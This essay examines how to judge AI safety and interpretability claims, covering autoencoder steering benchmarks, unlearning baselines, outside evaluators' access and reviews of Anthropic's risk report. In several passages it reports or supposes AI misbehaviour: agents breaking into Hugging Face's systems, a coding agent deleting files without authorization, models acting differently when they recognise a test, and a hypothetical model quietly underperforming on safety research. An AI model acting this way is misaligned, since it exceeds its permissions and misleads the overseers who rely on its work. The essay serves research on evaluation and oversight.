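| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

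The difference method averages the activations of texts with the concept, then subtracts the average for texts without it. This takes one line of arithmetic, and it beat the autoencoder at both tasks.

Poor labels explain most of the autoencoder's failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the feature, the autoencoder's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is still no better than counting words, which suggests that the machine-written texts were too easy to classify to reveal differences between the stronger methods. The same change didn't help steering, so the low steering score needs another explanation.

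Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered one. They found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that make the model write about it. To find the second kind, they turned up each feature while the model continued a neutral phrase, and measured whether the words associated with the feature became more probable. They then dropped features with little effect and repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model:

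| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench, but not all of it came from better features. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared before they applied any filter. They suggest this happened because their rerun used different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable. Either cause might also change the baselines' scores in a rerun, but Arad and colleagues copied those scores from AxBench.

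Each concept in the test has its own feature, so when the filter drops a feature, it also removes that concept from the average. The copied baseline scores still cover every concept. A fair comparison would require rerunning LoRA and prompting on only the concepts that remain.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written labels with human ones. They used posts from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic, and matched each tag to features that were active mainly on posts with that tag. On several sites, steering with the 50 best matches scored close to the LoRA figure from AxBench. They developed the method without using one of the two layers they tested, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole result. But they too copied the LoRA score, which came from a different and possibly harder set of concepts. They reran prompting,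 which also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's and still beat the autoencoder.

These replies show that AxBench underestimated how well autoencoders steer models, but not that autoencoders beat a prompt, which anyone can write in a minute. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that prompting is hard to match because developers train models to follow instructions, and see feature steering mainly as a research tool. Researchers are still studying how to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best ones for steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 includes evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

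### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues point out that in all of these failures, the researchers knew the concept beforehand. A linear classifier needs labelled examples, so it can't replace an autoencoder for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

Suppose a newspaper has click counts for thousands of headlines and wants to know what attracts readers. It can train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label is then a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which this method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, common word sequences or simply asking a language model. Human raters also judged its hypotheses more helpful. Movva, one of Peng's colleagues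 on the paper, led that study, so an independent replication would be useful.

An unreliable feature does less harm here than in a monitor, because once the newspaper has a hypothesis, it can mark which headlines mention protests and count the clicks without using the feature again.

Simpler methods can make this kind of discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that disagreed with many labels in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and marked 25% of the labels as wrong. In a collection of human and AI writing, the researchers used another feature to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found both faults using ordinary logistic regression.

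But by then they already knew what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear classifiers alone, though they think other methods might have found such faults with more time. A better comparison would be to give two groups of researchers the same faulty datasets, have one group use autoencoders and the other linear classifiers, and count the faults each group finds in a day.

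A newer tool has been tested in roughly this way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They then gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model trained to misbehave, and these agents outperformed the baselines. The test measures the result a safety team wants, but Anthropic both built the tool and ran the comparison.

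Even on ease of reading, autoencoders now have a stronger rival in the original network's own neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz's October 2026 post *I Can See Everything* discusses a preliminary audit by the company Goodfire, which looked separately at the positive and negative activity of each neuron in an open model, Qwen3-32B. Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main function. If that holds up, researchers could read the neurons directly, without training an autoencoder. Mowshowitz warns that the 90% isn't directly comparable with much lower earlier estimates.

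Both laboratories have since moved towards practical results. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026, towards work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months.

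Neither change has ended work on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a new type. In October, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored further designs on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, with five seeds each. This improves on the earlier method, since the 2025 study compared eight designs and found the newer ones slightly better, but by less than the noise.

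### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material, such as a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Most methods adjust the model's parameters, which can also damage its other abilities. The simplest alternatives leave the parameters unchanged. A developer can instruct the model not to discuss the material, or can block questions and answers that mention it.

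*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested prompts and filters on popular unlearning benchmarks and found they can be highly effective, alone or combined with fine-tuning. A prompt removes no knowledge from the model, so a benchmark on which prompting does well can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that has it but doesn't reveal it. The paper therefore recommends these baselines as a check on new benchmarks, even for developers who would never use them in a product.

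Whether a filter is a fair baseline depends on the claim. If a company offers its model only through an online service, users see only filtered answers, so an unlearning method should have to beat the filter on how much unwanted material it blocks, how many harmless questions it refuses, and how much it costs. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't make other people keep the filter. The claim is then about what remains inside the model, and testing it requires more than reading the model's answers. One possible check is to train a linear classifier on the model's activations and see whether it can still pick out the removed facts.

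Newer work has adopted these baselines. *GUARD* (2025) introduces a method that restricts the model's output during generation, and compares it with prompts, output filtering, and methods that retrain the model. The comparison with filtering is especially important because GUARD is more like a filter than like retraining.

Sparse autoencoders have also been compared with simple alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tried to suppress a model's knowledge of biological weapons by holding related features at fixed values. This method worked less well than the baselines.

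### A random player on selected games

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games, records both the points an agent scores and the harms it causes, such as deception. The paper reported that an agent trained to maximise points behaved less morally than one choosing actions at random. It also reported that agents based on language models scored more points and caused less harm than the random agent.

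Someone who later tried to reproduce the work objected that the main results cover only 30 of the 134 games. The paper calls these the test set, but it selected games in which agents trained for points did badly on the measures of behaviour. This selection accounts for some of the trained agent's bad record.

This effect can be large. Suppose that the trained agent is on average exactly as harmful as the random player across all 134 games, and that the differences between games follow a normal curve. In the 30 games where the trained agent compares worst, it will look more harmful by an average of 1.3 standard deviations. The paper did not use exactly this selection rule, so the figure is only illustrative.

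Researchers need games in which seeking points leads to harm to test methods for reducing that harm, so the 30 selected games suit a comparison of such methods. Supporting a claim about how reward-seeking agents behave in general requires the results from all 134 games.

The second objection is that the trained agent practised each game about 500 times, or perhaps 8,000 if the critic has read the code correctly, while the language models had no practice and saw only the current scene. A difference in their results could therefore come from the practice, the language models' lack of history or the type of agent. Comparing both with a random player doesn't separate these causes. Giving both the same practice and information would rule out the first two.

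### Capability as a baseline

Some safety scores rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the safety scores and general capabilities of dozens of models, and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with both capability and training compute. The title is the paper's term for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

To correct for this, a researcher can first measure the relationship in models that do not use the new method. If C is a model's capability score, a straight line gives the expected safety score:

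expected safety = a + b·C

The method's contribution is then the measured safety score minus the expected one. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of capability comes with 0.8 points on a safety test. A company's old model scores 60 on capability and 70 on safety, exactly as expected for an ordinary model. Its new model, which uses a new safety method, scores 75 and 83. An ordinary model with a capability score of 75 would be expected to score 70 + 0.8 × 15 = 82 on safety, so the method accounts for only one point of the 13-point gain the company could announce. An expected score estimated from a few dozen models could easily be off by more than one point.

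Training the same model with and without the method, as in the ablations described earlier, gives a clearer answer. Researchers should still report the capability of both versions, because the method may change that too. For example, an unlearning method that damages the whole model will score well on forgetting, and a model that refuses every request will never give a harmful answer.

A safety test can be useful even when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes in medical advice, patients benefit whatever the cause. But a developer could get the same benefit by waiting for the next model, so the score is poor evidence for a special safety method. Safety research has more to add where scores stay flat or get worse as models become more capable.

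## Judging safety claims when evidence is withheld

Most of the comparisons in the previous section used open models, so anyone could repeat the experiments. Companies' safety claims about their own newest models are harder to check. The model may run only inside the company, and the evidence may include customers' conversations or training methods the company wants to keep secret. Outsiders' conclusions then depend on what the company lets them see and do.

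### Four kinds of access

Suppose a company reports that a new stage of safety training reduced unauthorized file deletions by its coding agent from 4% of tasks to 1%. This raises the same questions as a claim about a new architecture: whether a rerun gives similar numbers, whether the improvement holds in a fair comparison, and whether the new training caused it.

Readers who have only the company's report can't answer these questions, but they can still find weaknesses in it. If each version of the agent attempted 200 tasks, the figures amount to 8 deletions against 2, a difference of slightly less than two standard errors. Readers may also notice that only the new version was told to leave files alone.

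With raw evidence, such as full records of the 400 attempts, an outsider can recount the deletions and look for any the company missed. This check can confirm the two percentages for those attempts, but not that fresh attempts would give similar ones. There may also be more evidence than an outsider can read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

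If the outsider chooses the tests and the company runs them, the company can't pick the tasks that suit its new model. The outsider could also ask for a fairer comparison, such as one where the old agent gets the same instruction as the new one. But the outsider still has to trust the company to run the tests as requested and report every result.

An outsider who runs the tests doesn't have to trust the company's reported results. But finding out whether the new training caused the improvement usually requires an ablation, which means retraining the model without that stage. Nobody can do this through an API, and an evaluator inside the company would need the company's computers to do it.

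| Access | Do the numbers come back? | Does the gain survive a fair comparison? | What caused the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Can't tell | Can't tell, though some unfairness may be visible | Can't tell |
| Seeing raw evidence | Only a recount of the same attempts | Can't tell, though more unfairness may be visible | Clues only |
| Choosing the tests | Yes, if the company reports honestly | Yes, if the company reports honestly | Only if the company agrees to retrain |
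| Running the tests | Yes | Yes, if the older version is available | Only with the means to retrain |

Evaluators often get a mixture of these. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each chose and ran safety tests on the other's released models without seeing confidential evidence. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, and could also read the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

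Tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If an agent deletes files in 0.3% of tasks, there is about a 5% chance (0.997^1,000) of seeing no deletions in 1,000 tests. A perfect score on 1,000 tests therefore can't rule out 3,000 deletions in a million real tasks. Records of real use may be more informative, but usually only the company has them.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found its tests of GPT-6 Astra less useful for this reason. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each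 would misbehave.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an evaluator can learn mainly by reading. That part covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised the rating after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the older one.

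*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from the models it had in July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

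This last doubt greatly weakens the report as evidence. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and that the company's methods would give a reassuring result 95% of the time if it is. If they would also give one 70% of the time when the risk is high, the odds that the risk is low rise from 4 to

4 × 0.95 / 0.70 = 5.4,

which makes the reader 84% sure. If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same result would make the reader 97% sure. METR gave no such probabilities, but the example shows why a reassuring result means little if the methods might have produced it anyway.

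The reviewers agreed with the low rating because the model can't do much harm. Such a model is safe whether or not its alignment training worked, so the rating is weak evidence that the training worked. The conclusion may not hold for the next model, which may be more capable. Anthropic would then need evidence about its training and safeguards that the reviewers did not find in this report.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted this safeguard too much. METR still agreed with the overall rating, mostly because the models' capabilities were limited.

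Something similar happened with the same report's section on AI speeding up AI research. METR had much more access for this review, including extensive data from outside the report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's text. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet making research twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

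In both cases, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. Two sections of one company's report can't establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to think the public version of a safety report probably favours the company somewhat.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. The review is more credible because Anthropic allowed its criticism to be published. A veto is still a problem across many reviews, because a company could block the least favorable ones and allow the rest.

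### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

Both companies have since promised outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length. The table compares the main terms. Where OpenAI's terms differ between assessors, it uses Apollo's.

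| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records, but no internal Slack |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff members in advance |
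| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Approval and delay | METR needs no approval to publish | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Explaining redactions | METR can describe what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal | Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

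METR is the only evaluator with this much access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's assessors have different jobs. Apollo will spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

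METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample copies of the model saved during training and design its own experiments. This could show whether a behaviour is real and when it appeared. To find out which part of the training caused it, OpenAI would probably have to repeat some of the run without that part. OpenAI acknowledges that the task is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

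Critics object that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking with employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

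OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its terms may be adequate for a narrow question, such as whether a particular set of tests has gaps, but they are much less suitable for finding problems nobody thought to include in the scope.

Anthropic's terms are better for that purpose, but they don't make METR a regulator. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only the access Anthropic chooses to keep granting. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies provide access and free use of their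 models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next assessment has some reason to be lenient in the current one, though METR's October review was not especially lenient.

### A comparison that only the company could run

Some safety findings could come only from experiments that outsiders cannot run. Suppose a company suspects that its newest, unreleased model does worse work on safety research without saying so. The company gives the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model shows almost no gap.

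Matching the tasks keeps their difficulty from explaining the result. The earlier model provides a second check, because it should also have done worse on the safety versions if they were harder or less clearly written. But this check works only if that model completed a reasonable share of the items. If it completed 2%, the same proportional drop would be less than one percentage point and easy to miss.

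The strength of the evidence also depends on how many separate tasks there were. Say each framing had 500 graded items. If all the items were independent, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of 2.1 points and would be very unlikely to be chance. But items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With m items per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of

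√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the 500 items came from 25 tasks of 20 items each and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 2.6 and the standard error would be 5.5 points, almost as large as the gap. Comparing the two framings task by task would recover some of the lost precision, so an outsider needs results for each task as well as the two percentages.

Even a clear gap could have more than one cause. The model might have ethical doubts about some of the safety tasks, or it might have had less training on work described as safety work. A useful ablation would keep the safety framing and remove only the ethically troubling purpose. If the gap disappeared, the doubts would be a likely cause.

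To check the result properly, an outsider would need:

- the tasks in both framings, or a random sample of them
- the number of tasks, items and repeated runs, with the scores for each task
- the grading rules, and whether the graders could see the framing
- the earlier model's scores under each framing
- the same model versions, tools and computing budget
- copies of the new model saved during training, to see when the gap appeared
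- a list of the other comparisons that the company ran but did not publish

Much of this should be uncontroversial. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty, document their test configurations and check AI graders against human experts.

If the company later released the model but not the tasks, outsiders could test it on matched tasks of their own. A similar gap would strongly support the original result, because the tasks would have been chosen independently. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, because the new tasks might not provoke the same doubts.

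Until then, it would be reasonable to believe that the company had found a gap, because it would have little reason to invent an embarrassing finding. The reported size of the gap would deserve less trust. The possibility of such a gap also matters to evaluators who use AI agents to read evidence, as the Hugging Face investigators did, because an agent might do that work badly without saying so. Evaluators could test for this by planting known problems in the evidence and counting how many the agent reports.

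### Is the secrecy worth its cost?

Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Customers also have a right to privacy, and publishing test questions can spoil a test because later models may train on them.

The hardest case is evidence about how a company is speeding up its own research. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how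 to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR.

This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. The loss is considerable because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't check whether they would read it differently. METR did this work under older terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so this case doesn't show how the narrower redaction categories announced in October will work.

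The case for secrecy is much weaker for the details needed to judge a comparison. The company with the matched coding tasks could publish the number of tasks, the score for each one and a few example pairs without revealing how it trained the model. If a detail is dangerous, a company can still show it to evaluators. For an October 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could judge whether the redactions misled readers. Showing the same evidence to a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company, would reveal whether the conclusion depends on who reads it. The company could do this without publishing its secrets, though it would have to trust a few more people with them.
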